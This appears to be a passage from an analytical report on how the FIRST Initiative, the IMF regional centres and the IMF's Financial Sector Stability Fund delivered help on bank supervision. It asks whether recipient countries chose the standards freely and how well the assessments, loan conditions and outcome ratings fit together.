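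It is unclear how much this matters, because a referral can start with the recipient. Corvania's central bank might complain to a World Bank officer that it has no inspection manual, and the officer might know where to find the money. Or the officer might propose the manual, draft the application and ask the governor to sign it. FIRST would record both projects as World Bank referrals with signed requests. The signature shows that somebody in authority agreed to the project, but not whose idea it was.

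To lower the risk, the consultants recommended more direct contact with recipients, including visits by the management unit before some projects. They also wanted FIRST to continue a publicity drive from 2009 and 2010, which had brought in a growing share of direct applications. In that drive, FIRST had attended regional meetings and approached possible recipients about particular topics, such as financial-sector strategies. This may well have reached regulators who did not know that help existed. But if FIRST chose the topic and approached the recipient, the application was hardly spontaneous, even when no World Bank officer referred it. The share of direct applications is therefore also an imperfect measure of demand.

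The consultants' evidence that recipients wanted the projects is more encouraging. They call the evidence of ownership, meaning the recipient's own commitment to the work, very strong for FIRST. The 2009 survey covered ownership specifically, got a good response rate, and its results confirmed this. We give this some weight, because officials who feel that a donor has pushed a project on them can say so in a survey. But the respondents had accepted free help and might want more of it, and a survey of recipients cannot include governments that turned FIRST down or never applied. Officials can also be fully committed to a project that they would not have chosen without pressure from investors or lenders.

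FIRST's score of 3.3 for relevance is only limited further evidence of demand, because a project could score well even if a donor had thought of it. The consultants' scoring chart lists four components of relevance: whether a project deals with important development issues, whether it fits national policy, whether it fits SECO's priorities, and whether it is coordinated with other aid. Only the first two concern the recipient, and a donor's idea could meet all four.

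Donors also decided what countries could ask for. SECO helped persuade FIRST to concentrate on fewer parts of the financial sector and fewer places. When FIRST later returned to microfinance (very small loans to poor people), the consultants urged SECO to challenge the move because other donors already covered the field. SECO's managers replied that other donors to FIRST had requested it, and that FIRST would keep to areas nobody else covered. Neither side mentions whether any country had asked for help with microfinance, though the exchange is brief and countries may well have asked. The consultants note that recipient countries sat on the steering committees of the IMF's African regional centres, but mention no such seats at FIRST.

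FIRST passes the test of who asked in form, and probably often in substance. We doubt that many governments received projects they actively disliked. But a signed request for something on a donor's list, perhaps suggested by the institution that had just assessed the country, is fairly modest evidence that the country chose the underlying standard for itself.

### After 2010

SECO's managers agreed in 2011 to support another phase of FIRST and planned to seek internal approval by the end of that year. The fund then roughly doubled in size. The World Bank's *FIRST Initiative Overview* (June 2015) lists over 600 projects in 115 countries, worth more than $120 million. The September figures in the table above are higher by 80 projects and $15 million. FIRST is unlikely to have added that much in under three months, so one of the two sets is probably rounded or out of date.

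By then FIRST had also begun to fund longer programmes, which the World Bank presents as a response to clients who needed more comprehensive support. The consultants had recommended something similar in 2011. Even so, the roughly 340 projects FIRST added between June 2010 and September 2015 averaged about $210,000, only slightly more than earlier projects.

The World Bank also reported that FIRST's projects had "facilitated" over $900 million from other donors and development agencies since 2007. This would be several times FIRST's own spending and would help explain why small projects might matter. But it is unclear what counts as facilitating, or how much of the money would have come anyway.

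FIRST stayed active in deposit insurance, which repays customers when their bank fails. The World Bank's *Building deposit insurance systems in developing countries* reports that FIRST funded 16 projects over a decade to set up or strengthen such schemes. The number of countries with deposit insurance rose from 84 in 2003 to 125 in 2016. FIRST can have directly helped in only a minority of these cases, and the World Bank links the increase to the loss of confidence in banks after the 2008 crisis. Governments that introduced deposit insurance with FIRST's help in those years had strong reasons of their own to do so.

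The latest record of the fund that we found is the World Bank's 2023 *Crisis Simulation Exercise Handbook*, a guide to rehearsing a financial crisis, which acknowledges FIRST's financial support. We did not find a closing date for the fund, a full list of its later donors or an evaluation of the projects it approved after 2010. We also did not find how many applications FIRST rejected, or how many governments declined a project that the World Bank or IMF had suggested. The number of governments that declined would be more useful than any of the ratings above for judging whether recipients were free to say no.

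The consultants had urged FIRST to set aside money to check on projects up to three years after they ended. Such checks could have shown whether new laws and manuals stayed in use, but we found no results from any.

The World Bank's Finance for Development (F4D) is a plausible successor to FIRST because of its role, origins and donors, but we found no document that calls it one. The *Finance for Development Factsheet* describes F4D as the Bank's main platform for donor money in this field. F4D consolidates earlier work under one fund and builds on existing trust funds, which the factsheet does not name. Its donors include SECO and Canada, along with Austria, the European Commission and the Gates Foundation.

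F4D is also openly linked to lending. According to the World Bank's *Why F4D*, its grants influence the design of large World Bank loans, and in the 2023 fiscal year they were informing $1.5 billion of lending. This may be a good use of donors' money, since a loan can pay for reforms that a $200,000 project can only recommend. But it makes it harder to tell whether a country could refuse the help without losing anything else. A finance minister who turns down a study meant to shape next year's loan may reasonably wonder what will happen to the loan, even if no formal condition connects the two.

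## Programme records: IMF regional centres, the stability fund and supervisor training

FIRST paid for short projects one at a time. The IMF's regional centres instead send the same advisers to the same countries for years, and its Financial Sector Stability Fund pairs a review of a country's financial system with a programme of help. The IMF also trains bank supervisors in large numbers. The records of this work contain some evidence missing for FIRST, including cases of governments turning down help and an account of how often help came alongside an IMF loan.

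### How a regional centre works

A regional centre is an IMF office that serves a group of neighbouring countries, usually from a base in one of them. Its core staff are resident advisers who travel around the region, each specialising in a subject such as tax, statistics or bank supervision. For narrower tasks they bring in short-term experts, sometimes officials from a neighbouring central bank. Specialists at IMF headquarters in Washington check the quality of the work.

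A steering committee of member countries, donors and the IMF oversees each centre. It typically meets once a year to review progress and endorse the next work plan. If Corvania belonged to such a centre, its central bank could ask the supervision adviser for an inspection manual, and a Corvanian delegate could argue for the manual in committee. Corvania would then have a say in how the region shares out its help, but it would still have no say in what Principle 20 requires.

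According to the IMF's 2025 brochure *Regional Capacity Development Centers*, donors and host countries provide over 75 percent of the centres' resources, and the IMF and member countries pay for the rest. Most centres have several donors. The one in Almaty, which serves the Caucasus, Central Asia and Mongolia, has nine partners, including China, Russia, the United States and the host, Kazakhstan. Having several donors probably makes it harder for any one of them to steer the work. SECO, the Swiss agency that also helped fund FIRST, wrote in 2011 that it had ample scope to shape programmes it ran jointly with the IMF, but less in the African centres.

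### From one centre to seventeen

The first regional technical assistance centre opened in 1993 to serve the Pacific islands. The IMF added one in the Caribbean in 2001, two in Africa in 2002 and 2003, and one in the Middle East in 2004. According to the IMF's *Review of the Fund's Regional Technical Assistance Centers* (2005), the Pacific and Caribbean centres were set up because serving those regions by the usual means had proved too costly, the African centres because African leaders had called for more help, and the Middle Eastern centre partly to help countries rebuild basic institutions after conflict.

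By 2025 the IMF had seventeen regional centres. Twelve mainly advise governments and five mainly teach, including the Joint Vienna Institute, which dates from 1992 and is older than the Pacific centre. The web version of the IMF's *Regional Capacity Development Centers*, updated in June 2026, lists 125 countries and territories served by the twelve advisory centres. Only two of these, India and South Africa, have seats on the Basel Committee. The IMF plans to open another centre in Rome by January 2027 to serve southeast Europe.

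Bank supervision is a fairly small part of what the centres do. The IMF brochure describes a success at nearly every centre, and most of these concern taxes, budgets, statistics or monetary policy. The exception is Morocco, where the Middle Eastern centre helped the central bank introduce a new way of reviewing banks' business models, governance and risks. The central bank wrote a manual, tested the method and trained its supervisors before using it widely. It now links each bank's capital requirement to its rating, so a badly run bank has to hold more capital.

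### What reviewers found in 2005 and 2011

IMF staff wrote the 2005 review but drew on independent evaluations of the Pacific, Caribbean and African centres. The evaluators thought the centres had clearly strengthened countries' ownership of the help they received, because governments chose the topics and planned the work with advisers they knew. They were less impressed with how the steering committees checked results. Countries were supposed to examine one another's progress at committee meetings but seldom did, and progress reports listed visits and seminars with almost no information about their effects.

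It was also sometimes unclear who made the final decision on a work plan. Specialists in Washington complained to the IMF reviewers that plans occasionally included work at the edge of their expertise because a government, or the IMF department responsible for the region, had wanted it. The specialists saw this as a quality control problem, but it is mildly encouraging as evidence about choice, because it suggests that governments could sometimes get help that the IMF's experts would not have picked for them.

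It is less certain that the centres increased the total amount of help. In the 2005 fiscal year they delivered 34 person-years of assistance worldwide, up from about 4 in 1998, while headquarters delivered 167. But in the countries served by the East African centre, which opened in October 2002, help from headquarters fell from 17.2 person-years in the 2002 fiscal year to 8.5 in 2005. The centre supplied 9.1 in 2005, so the total hardly changed. These countries seem mainly to have received a different kind of help, from advisers closer to them, rather than more help.

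The consultants who evaluated FIRST for SECO in 2011 also examined the East and West African centres. They warned that the centres might be too stretched to cover all their countries and subjects, and recommended a few well-run projects in countries committed to reform. They also advised against giving the host countries a disproportionate share. SECO's managers agreed and promised to raise both points with the steering committees.

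Focusing on committed governments is a sensible way to spend a small budget, but these governments would tend to succeed and report strong ownership even if the help had little influence on what they wanted.

### The Caucasus and Central Asia centre

The most detailed recent evidence comes from the IMF's *External Mid-Term Evaluation of the Caucasus, Central Asia, and Mongolia Regional Capacity* (2025), by the consulting firm BDO. It covers the centre's work from February 2021, when it opened online because of the pandemic, to September 2024. BDO examined 24 of the centre's 124 projects closely and scored them on a scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent).

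| Criterion | Central banking and financial supervision | All projects |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Coherence with other help | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Effectiveness | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Efficiency | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Sustainability | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Overall | 3.5 | 3.2 |

The score in the middle column also covers projects outside supervision, such as building a market for short-term lending between banks in Uzbekistan. It is based on few cases, since the 24 projects came from four IMF departments. Still, central banks did better than most of the centre's clients. BDO notes that central banks tend to have more technical capacity and lose fewer of their trained staff, perhaps because they pay better.

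Help with supervision depended on how developed each country's supervision already was. Mongolia's central bank was just starting to direct its inspectors to the riskiest banks, so it received a long programme in several phases. Georgia was further ahead and asked for narrower advice, such as on the risk that the other party to a trade fails to pay. The centre also helped Georgia's banks move to a new accounting rule for bad loans. This was effective but made the new figures impossible to compare with the old ones. BDO thought the centre could have foreseen this problem.

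The parties did not always agree on the results. Mongolia's central bank thought the help had already led to major banking reforms, while the IMF's advisers saw how the country made decisions as a continuing obstacle. BDO concluded that it would take time to know whether the longer reforms had worked.

BDO found that requests for help usually came from the country's own authorities and not from loan conditions, because only two of the nine members, Armenia and Tajikistan, had active IMF lending programmes when it wrote. A third programme, Georgia's, had been suspended since 2023. Georgia, Kazakhstan and Mongolia were keen on help with supervision because their governments had a stated policy of moving closer to international standards. But the FSAPs had also named this as a priority, so it is hard to tell how far the governments had arrived at the policy on their own.

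BDO also found several governments that declined to carry out the centre's recommendations or wanted no more help after a first visit to plan a project. One treasury withdrew after some initial training. BDO attributed these decisions to changes of personnel and domestic politics. The centre generally did not persist where it found no interest, though it later tried to win back reluctant tax authorities with visits and a regional meeting.

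This is fairly good evidence that countries could refuse and lose only the aid, which is the second and most important of the four tests. But the known refusals mostly concern tax collection. Foreign regulators and investors may notice if a government turns down advice on supervising banks, while refusing advice on taxing large companies may draw little reaction abroad.

### The stability fund, step by step

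The stability fund started in November 2017 to help low- and lower-middle-income countries and states affected by conflict or weak institutions. A country first requests a Financial Sector Stability Review. IMF staff discuss the request with the World Bank to avoid duplicating its work, then make a short visit to settle the scope. A larger team of IMF staff and outside experts then examines how well the authorities can detect and handle risks to the financial system. IMF statisticians check whether the necessary data exist.

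The team turns the gaps it finds into a work plan that ranks the proposed help by priority. The last step is a follow-up project, which may last several years and combine expert visits with a resident adviser in the central bank. According to the IMF, the fund's steering committee approves the list of countries that receive follow-up, after IMF staff have considered what the authorities want, how much help they can absorb and what other donors are doing.

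This committee consists of donors and international institutions. Recipients have no seats, unlike on a regional centre's committee. The first phase had nine donors: the European Investment Bank and the governments of Britain, Switzerland, Sweden, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, China and Saudi Arabia. All eight countries have institutions on the Basel Committee, so they help write the standards and also helped decide who received this aid. Nothing in the fund's records suggests that they used the aid to reward adoption.

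The Democratic Republic of the Congo went through the process fairly quickly. The review came out in September 2022, the central bank agreed to a work plan in March 2023, and the follow-up started within months. The country's bank supervisors had some tools for judging which banks were riskiest but used them inconsistently, and their regulations and inspection methods were out of date. The fund placed an adviser in the central bank to work on risks to the whole system, while the Central African regional centre's adviser handled bank supervision. By 2025 the central bank had a new method for scoring banks, a revised inspection manual and staff trained to review loan files.

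A stability review overlaps with an FSAP but differs from it in several ways.

| | FSAP | Stability review |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks for it | Most countries volunteer, but those whose financial troubles could spread abroad must take part | The country |
| Who carries it out | The IMF, usually with the World Bank in poorer countries | The IMF, in consultation with the World Bank |
| Grades | Four possible grades when assessors examine a standard in detail | None among the components the IMF lists |
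| Publication | If the government agrees | The IMF has published several, including those for the Congo and Uzbekistan |
| Aid | Separate, on request | A work plan, and in most cases a follow-up project |

The review probably exposes a country less than a graded assessment would. An investor can learn from it that Corvania's rules on insider lending are weak, but won't see Corvania graded "materially non-compliant". The review also comes with an offer of help, so a government that dislikes the findings can at least expect help fixing the problems. But combining the two makes it harder for a government to accept the findings and look for help elsewhere, or to ask for help with a problem that the team considers minor.

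Uzbekistan was partway through reforms when its first FSAP was published, partly because the IMF had already published a stability review in December 2020. The follow-up covered risks to the whole financial system, stress tests, and emergency loans to banks that run short of cash, but not risk-based supervision.

### What the first phase paid for

The first phase ran until December 2024 and cost $29.7 million, according to the IMF's *Financial Sector Stability Fund Phase I Key Achievements Report* (2025). About $11.4 million of this was spent on follow-up programmes in fifteen countries and territories, and $6.9 million on financial statistics. The IMF completed 26 reviews, five of them with money from other sources. It approved follow-up for every country except Bangladesh and Nicaragua. The report doesn't explain these exceptions, so it is unclear whether either government declined the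 help.

The fifteen follow-up programmes cost about $760,000 each on average, close to what FIRST had committed to a typical country over eight years. But the stability fund's money paid for one connected plan. The nine programmes that placed a resident adviser in the central bank were the most expensive, at roughly $1 million each compared with $370,000 for the other six. The IMF considers advisers well worth the cost, especially where staff are few. The fund's outside evaluators were more cautious and asked for clear rules on when to use advisers.

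Apart from the resident advisers' own work, there were 101 follow-up visits, of which 42 percent concerned regulation and supervision. That comes to about three visits per country over the whole phase. The results the IMF reports for supervision are of quite different kinds:

- In Djibouti, the central bank resumed inspecting banks on site, with guidance from its resident adviser.
- In The Gambia, supervisors tried out a risk-based examination and began to collect quarterly figures that show which borrowers owe the banks most. The central bank's board also approved a new banking bill.
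- In Uganda, the central bank gained a stress test that helps it reflect the risks of the five largest banks in the capital they hold.
- In Guinea, experts drafted a banking law and revised the rules on capital to match Basel II and III.
- In Zimbabwe, the central bank completed its rules for Basel III capital.

Djibouti's inspections and Uganda's capital levels count as outcomes because they are changes in how supervisors treat banks. A draft law in Guinea is an output, as is a bill that a central bank's board has approved but parliament has not passed.

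The fund's own targets blur this distinction. One target is for banks to have strong capital and liquidity, but the indicator is whether the country has put Basel II or III into its laws and regulations. A country could meet the target while its banks remained weak, or miss it despite having strong banks under a simpler rule. The indicator also matters for the third test, whether a country can choose another rule and still get help, because an adviser whose project is judged by it has a reason to favour Basel III.

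The programmes allowed some flexibility in practice. The Congolese central bank aligned its rules, including those on lending to related parties, with Basel III but used simplified approaches "where necessary". In the West Bank and Gaza, experts designed a system for closing failed banks that followed international standards but suited local conditions. Both cases adapted a standard, and it is unclear whether the fund would have paid for something quite different.

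Some projects stalled. Many central banks could not run the new procedures by themselves because they had too few staff or had lost the people the experts had trained. Political upheaval in Guinea delayed reform until 2022. Sri Lanka's adviser left early, in February 2023, after the country's economic crisis made it unsafe to stay. The pandemic disrupted work almost everywhere.

In a 2023 report, external evaluators judged that the fund had performed well and recommended renewing it. But they thought the follow-up projects paid too little attention to how much a central bank could absorb and how long reforms take, and they wanted better monitoring of whether countries acted on the advice. The IMF now assesses capacity first and usually limits a project to two or three subjects. The positive account of results above comes mostly from the IMF itself, with its project managers as a main source.

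### Reviews and loans

More than half of the 26 reviews took place in countries that had an IMF loan programme at the time or entered one within three years. The IMF presents this close link between reviews and lending as an achievement of the stability fund. In the Congo and Sierra Leone, better financial supervision became a structural benchmark, which is a reform the government agrees to complete by a set date and the IMF checks when it reviews the loan. The governments of the Congo, Cabo Verde and Nepal promised in their loan programme documents to carry out the reviews' recommendations.

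According to the IMF's *Financial Sector Stability Fund FY2025 Annual Report* (2025), Rwanda's programme also required it to publish statistics on financial firms other than banks by March 2025. The fund paid for a visit in the summer of 2024 to help produce them, and the central bank met the deadline.

The connection has practical advantages. An adviser who works in the central bank can tell the IMF's lending staff what is feasible, which may spare the country an unrealistic deadline. A government short of money and staff may also welcome help with a reform it has promised.

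But it weakens the case that adoption was voluntary. Suppose Corvania requests a review in a calm year, when it could ignore the recommendations with little consequence. Two years later its exports collapse and it needs a loan. The IMF already has a ranked list of reforms, and it makes the first item a benchmark for the loan. Nobody deceived Corvania, and it may still want the reform, but refusing now puts the loan at risk. As in the earlier example, a diagnosis raises the penalty for refusal, but here the institution that made the diagnosis also makes the loan.

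It is uncertain how many countries were in this position. The IMF's count includes countries that already had a loan when they asked for the review, and some of these may have asked in order to get help meeting the loan's terms. The IMF also states that the conditions matched the governments' own aims. That may well be true of many central banks, but the fund's records do not separate the reforms that governments wanted from those they merely accepted.

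### The second phase

The second phase began in May 2024 and will run to 2029. The IMF hoped to raise up to $40 million for it. By April 2025 it had secured $20.7 million from five first-phase donors (China, Luxembourg, Saudi Arabia, Sweden and Switzerland) and one new donor, South Korea. Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the European Investment Bank had not yet committed money. The IMF expected its funds to cover planned work until about April 2027.

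Demand for reviews has continued. Kenya, Madagascar, Papua New Guinea, Somalia and Vanuatu completed reviews in the year to April 2025. The IMF reports that by 2026 Bhutan, Kosovo, Mauritania, the Solomon Islands and Zambia had also completed reviews, and work had begun on one for Laos. Twelve follow-up programmes were under way, and those in Rwanda and Sierra Leone had ended.

Kosovo returned for a second review after finishing its first programme, and Zimbabwe returned for a new project on bank regulation and supervision alone. A government that returns after seeing what the help involves probably values it, and its return is better evidence of this than a first request. The repeat requests also suggest that reforms on this scale take longer than one programme, so it is too early to test whether the reforms last without support.

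### Training supervisors

Courses reach thousands of people, far more than the few dozen reached by advice to one central bank. The Joint Vienna Institute has trained more than 50,000 officials since 1992, according to the IMF brochure, and the Singapore centre more than 22,000. The Africa Training Institute in Mauritius trains about 1,000 a year. Host governments and donors pay much of the cost. Austria supports the institute in Vienna, and Japan and Singapore support the one in Singapore. But most of these officials studied general economic policy, and the totals do not show how many were bank supervisors.

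A better guide is an online course that the IMF runs with the Financial Stability Institute, the training arm of the Bank for International Settlements. The bank also hosts the Basel Committee's secretariat. The course lasts seven months and takes about 70 hours. Participants attend seven live seminars and work through the institute's tutorials, which are open only to central banks, supervisors and similar public bodies. Case studies show how supervisors have used Basel standards in countries including Peru, Nigeria, Rwanda and Switzerland.

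From 2018 to early 2025 the course had 3,000 participants from 130 countries, nearly a third of them from countries eligible for the stability fund. About 58 percent finished it. The IMF charged $74,000 of the cost to the stability fund, about $40 for each person who finished, though this leaves out much of the staff time. At that price, training is far cheaper than sending an adviser. A small central bank can also use it without asking anyone to examine its banks.

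A second course, on the risk of cyberattacks on banks, is open to the public. Of the 5,565 people who registered, 2,460 took an active part and 1,557 passed. One country that had suffered an attack enrolled 184 people before an IMF team came to advise it, and 83 of them completed the course. The fund also paid for officials from over 50 countries to attend yearly workshops on the subject.

The Toronto Centre, a Canadian non-profit that trains financial supervisors, has worked with the fund on a smaller scale. In March 2024 it joined a visit to the Congolese central bank to assess the gender balance of the bank's management.

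The Financial Stability Institute has close ties to the Basel Committee. Its tutorials may therefore teach supervisors more about how the Committee's standards work than about when a country would do better without one, a concern raised in the earlier discussion of learning. Case studies from Nigeria and Rwanda help, since they show supervisors using the standards in economies more like Corvania's.

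### Measuring what supervisors learned

Most of the evidence on training comes from satisfaction surveys, and almost all the results are good. About 95 percent of those who rated the joint course were satisfied or very satisfied, and participants in the cyber course gave it 4.6 out of 5. These ratings can show that a course was clear and well run, but not what anyone learned. People who dropped out may also be less likely to fill in the form.

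Tests before and after a course are more informative but less common. The IMF used them in three workshops on financial statistics in the year to April 2025, with 119 participants. It required an average gain of 15 percent between the two tests and a final score of at least 60 percent. Every workshop achieved the gain, but the IMF reports only that "at least half" of the participants reached the final score, so up to half may have fallen short. The participants were statisticians, and comparable figures for bank supervisors are harder to find.

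BDO found that the Caucasus and Central Asia centre tested learning only in isolated cases. One authority the centre had helped said it could not really judge the effect because nobody had measured its staff's skills beforehand. One of BDO's high-priority recommendations to the IMF was to run such tests.

Employers can judge better than trainees whether a course changed anyone's work, but their reports are mostly informal. The IMF printed statements from two governors whose central banks had received help from the stability fund. Kosovo's governor wrote that the bank's supervisors had moved towards a more risk-based approach but still needed support to put parts of it into practice. The governor of Sierra Leone's central bank gave even warmer praise. Both were thanking a donor in the donor's own report, so their praise is weak evidence, though the Kosovan governor was probably candid about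 the remaining gaps.

### From knowing a standard to applying it

A test can show that a Corvanian examiner understands Principle 20. To apply it, the examiner also needs the legal power to see a bank's loan files, company records that reveal who owns the borrower, and a governor who will act even when that owner is the bank chairman's son. If any of these is missing, the training may change nothing.

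Some projects have tried to close this gap by combining training with practice. In Armenia, the regional centre helped write supervision policies and procedures, held a workshop for the people who would use them, and then sent an Armenian official to Georgia to watch supervisors at work. Uzbekistan's central bank also valued advice from Georgia's, which had gone through the same reforms about ten years earlier. BDO thought such exchanges could persuade officials to consider changes they might dismiss if only people from rich countries recommended them.

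The Palestine Monetary Authority, which supervises banks in the West Bank and Gaza, had been testing them against one shock at a time when an IMF team advised it to test several together. The new tests showed that a combination of shocks would push several banks below the minimum level of capital. The authority promptly began to discuss how those banks could raise more capital.

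## Official evaluations: did aid follow the assessments, and did it work?

The records of FIRST, the regional centres and the stability fund cover only the countries each one served. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which works separately from the staff whose projects it reviews, has published two broader studies. The 2006 study examines the FSAP and the help countries received after it, and the 2022 study covers all of the IMF's technical assistance and training.

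### How much help followed

*Report on the Evaluation of the Financial Sector Assessment Program* (Goldsbrough, Kaufman and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 25 assessments in depth and surveyed officials in assessed countries. It found that the IMF department providing follow-up aid spent 1.1 person-years on it in the 2000 fiscal year and 14.7 in 2005, when it made up 18 percent of the department's technical assistance. Shared among 60 countries, the 2005 total would come to only about three months of one expert's time for each. The evaluators therefore thought that the assessments' overall effect would depend more on how other donors used them.

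They also checked whether each assessment gave a good basis for planning aid, which meant showing which recommendations mattered most, in what order to carry them out, and whether the country had the capacity to do so. The sample included 19 emerging and low-income countries, where aid was most likely to be needed. Only two of their assessments fully prioritised the recommendations, ten did so partly, and seven did so little or not at all. Six put the recommendations in a workable sequence, and 11 considered capacity. The assessments for Egypt and Kazakhstan listed so many priorities that they risked overwhelming the authorities. Chile's, one of the more recent, did well on all three points.

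When the evaluators asked officials where the assessment had been least useful, the most common answer, chosen by close to 60 percent of those who responded, was the identification of aid needs. A long unranked list lets governments pick what they want and donors pick what they would like to fund, and a central bank with few staff may not be in a strong position to argue with donors.

The IMF itself gave financial-sector help to 14 of the 25 countries, and in all but India and Tunisia the help roughly matched the main recommendations. Goldsbrough and colleagues point out that this was an easy test because so many of the lists of recommendations were unranked.

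Help from outside the IMF was apparently much rarer. Only 13 percent of the authorities in the survey agreed that they had received support from other international institutions or donors to carry out the recommendations. The question left out the IMF's own help, and any rich countries that answered would not have expected aid. But the figure is still hard to reconcile with FIRST's count of projects in 55 countries by June 2005. Some of those projects probably had nothing to do with an assessment, and officials may have thought of others as World Bank help because a World Bank officer ran them. The survey still suggests that many governments were assessed and then got little outside help in acting on the results, so any that reformed anyway had other reasons.

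### Why FIRST struggled to see the reports

FIRST existed largely to pay for follow-up to the assessments, yet it had difficulty getting the information it needed to design projects, mainly because of confidentiality. Donors could generally read only the summary reports that the IMF and World Bank published, and these might appear too long after the assessors' first visit for donors to plan around. Sometimes a donor received the few pages about a project it might fund, but without the rest it could not tell whether that project was more urgent than others. Any further access depended on whether someone at the donor agency knew someone at the IMF or the World Bank. FIRST faced these limits even though both institutions had helped found it and sat on its governing council.

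Donors asked for earlier notice of assessments, faster access to reports and a briefing on the main findings during the assessors' visit. The evaluators agreed that follow-up needed better coordination, but they were wary of turning assessments into a way to design aid and loans. Corvania's central bank might also show the assessors fewer files if it expected every donor to read about the loan to the chairman's son. Secrecy also limits the pressure that an unfavourable assessment can create. Letting the government decide which donors see the findings would keep most of the protection secrecy gives and still allow the government to seek help.

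Years later, some donors to the IMF's wider aid programme similarly complained that they still did not receive all the reports they should have. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Assessment of IMF Capacity Development, 2012–2020*, a chapter of the 2022 study, also cites a staff estimate that the IMF had published about 7 percent of its technical assistance reports from 2018 to 2020.

The IMF changed its policy in the 2022 fiscal year. It moved towards publishing summaries of certain important reports unless the recipient objects within 20 days. It also cut the time a recipient has to object to sharing reports with donors from 60 days to 30. Donors should get information sooner as a result, but a government that wants privacy now has to act quickly to keep it. (These rules concern reports on the aid itself, and not the FSAP assessments.)

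### Keeping assessors away from the aid

The IMF department in charge of the assessments did not allow the leader of a country's assessment to take part in later technical assistance to that country. The rule was meant to keep the findings impartial, since an assessor who expected to return as an adviser would have a reason to find problems that called for advice, or to recommend the kind of reform they knew best. It removed this incentive for the person who led Corvania's assessment.

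The drawback was a loss of continuity, which several officials told the evaluators they regretted. By the end of an assessment, its leader knows the country's laws, its banks and the officials who will have to carry out the reforms. A new adviser must learn much of this from scratch. From early 2005 the IMF asked assessment leaders to write the managers of technical assistance a note on the main recommendations and priorities. But the note was not supposed to set out an aid programme or judge the country's capacity to carry one out, so it could leave out some of the most useful things the leader had learned.

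A stricter rule barred anyone who had led technical assistance to a country from later leading its assessment, because that person would partly be grading his or her own work. Goldsbrough and colleagues considered this restriction well justified. But both rules applied only to leaders. Other members of an assessment team sometimes joined aid missions, so the expert who graded Corvania on insider lending might return to advise on it. That expert has at least as much opportunity as the leader to create demand for his or her own services.

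The World Bank had no such policy. In several of the 25 countries, plans for technical assistance or lending came up during the assessment. As with the stability fund's reviews, a government could hear about a weakness and a remedy together, but the assessors' institution also had an interest in the findings. The evaluators mention the contrast only in a footnote and do not compare the quality of the two institutions' findings, so it is unclear whether the IMF's rule made its assessments more honest.

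The rule applied to individual staff, so the IMF could still assess Corvania, advise it and lend to it, as long as different people did each.

### Assessments and loan conditions

Aid and loan conditions expanded in the same years. From 1995 to 2000, the average IMF loan programme contained 3.2 structural conditions (required reforms) a year on the financial sector. From 2001 to 2003 it contained 5.4, an increase of about 70 percent. Other structural conditions rose only from 10.7 to 12.2.

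The evaluators call the first group "FSAP-related", but it includes every condition on financial reform, problem banks or the business environment, including bankruptcy law, whether or not the country had been assessed. The label is therefore a little misleading, and the increase does not show that assessments led to conditions. Goldsbrough and colleagues tested whether they did, using data on 93 loan programmes from 1995 to 2003, 23 of which began within two years after an assessment. They concluded that the main influence on conditions was how far a country had liberalised its financial system, for example by letting banks set interest rates and choose their borrowers, rather than the assessment itself.

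The details support a more modest conclusion. Their index of liberalisation, L, runs from 0 for a fully controlled system to 1 for a fully liberalised one. In the fitted model, an earlier assessment multiplies the expected number of financial conditions by

exp(1.39 − 2.99L).

This equals 1 when L is about 0.46. An assessment goes with more conditions below that level and fewer above it. At 0.65, the average for countries with an assessment, the model predicts about 43 percent fewer conditions with an assessment than without one. The simple average was also lower for programmes that followed an assessment, at 6.5 financial conditions in total against about 10.3 for the others.

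The evaluators suggest that an assessment of a fairly liberal system may reassure the IMF that it does not need to attach conditions. Another possible explanation is that countries that volunteered for an assessment already had sounder banks. No assessed country in the data scored below 0.42, so the prediction of extra conditions for heavily controlled systems is mostly an extrapolation. In this model, liberalisation had a clear effect only in combination with an assessment. The safest conclusion is that assessments did not generally bring more conditions, at least in the countries that had them early on.

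The evaluators also compared loan conditions with the assessors' recommendations in seven countries that had substantial programmes after an assessment. The two matched well in Cameroon, the Dominican Republic and Ghana, and overlapped little in Brazil and Jordan. Brazil's programme concentrated on selling the remaining state-owned banks, although the assessors had given higher priority to restructuring the large federal banks and improving supervision. In Bulgaria, an intermediate case, the conditions covered failed banks and privatisation but left out the weaknesses in supervision that the assessors had found.

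This matters for the second test, whether a country could refuse and lose only the aid. In 2002 Bulgaria's supervisors could probably have declined advice on supervision without breaking the terms of a loan. Ghana could less easily refuse, because its loan conditions followed the assessment closely. Investors seem to have added little pressure. Most of the market participants the evaluators interviewed knew little about the published reports, though Bulgaria's report appears to have helped the country get a better credit rating.

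### How the IMF rates its projects

The 2022 study deals more directly with whether aid worked. Its main report, *The IMF and Capacity Development* (Kell, Stedman and colleagues, 2022), found the IMF's help from 2012 to 2020 "relevant, valued, and broadly effective". Most of the figures come from a background paper with the same main title (Lamdany, 2022). They cover taxes, budgets and statistics as well as banking, and there were too few ratings to compare fields reliably.

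Under the rating system, a project's manager chooses its objectives from an IMF catalogue of about 100, and the outcomes that should lead to them from a list of almost 600. The manager also sets milestones, which are dated steps for the recipient to take. For Corvania, the objective might be stronger bank supervision. One outcome might be that examiners act on improper insider loans, and one milestone might be that the central bank adopts its new inspection manual by June.

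The manager is supposed to score each milestone and outcome at least once a year, in consultation with the authorities. The possible scores are 1 (not achieved), 2 (partially achieved), 3 (largely achieved) and 4 (fully achieved). An objective's score is in principle a weighted average of its outcome scores, but the manager can change it if it does not seem to fit the facts.

A project in Nigeria shows why the levels need separate scores. With the IMF's help, the central bank issued guidelines on stress testing and on how much extra capital banks should hold against their particular risks. The project manager rated most milestones as largely achieved but the outcomes as only partially achieved. FIRST's evaluators had found a similar gap between outputs and outcomes.

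### What the 55 percent figure means

The IMF completed 174 projects between 2015 and 2020, and 137 of them had a score for at least one objective or outcome. Lamdany estimates from four calculations that more than 55 percent of completed projects fully or largely achieved their objectives.

| What Lamdany counted | Approximate number with scores | Share counted as successful |
|---|---|---|
| Individual objectives | 138 | 60% |
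| Individual outcomes | 930 | 55% |
| Projects, by the average score of their objectives | 48 | 56% |
| Projects, by the average score of their outcomes | 131 | 52% |

The agreement between the four is mildly reassuring. But in the last two rows, a project counts as successful if its average score is above 2.5, halfway between "partially" and "largely" achieved. Suppose Corvania's project fully achieves a new reporting form, largely achieves a new method for planning inspections, and fails entirely to get examiners to act on insider loans. The scores are 4, 3 and 1, which average 2.7, so the project counts as a success.

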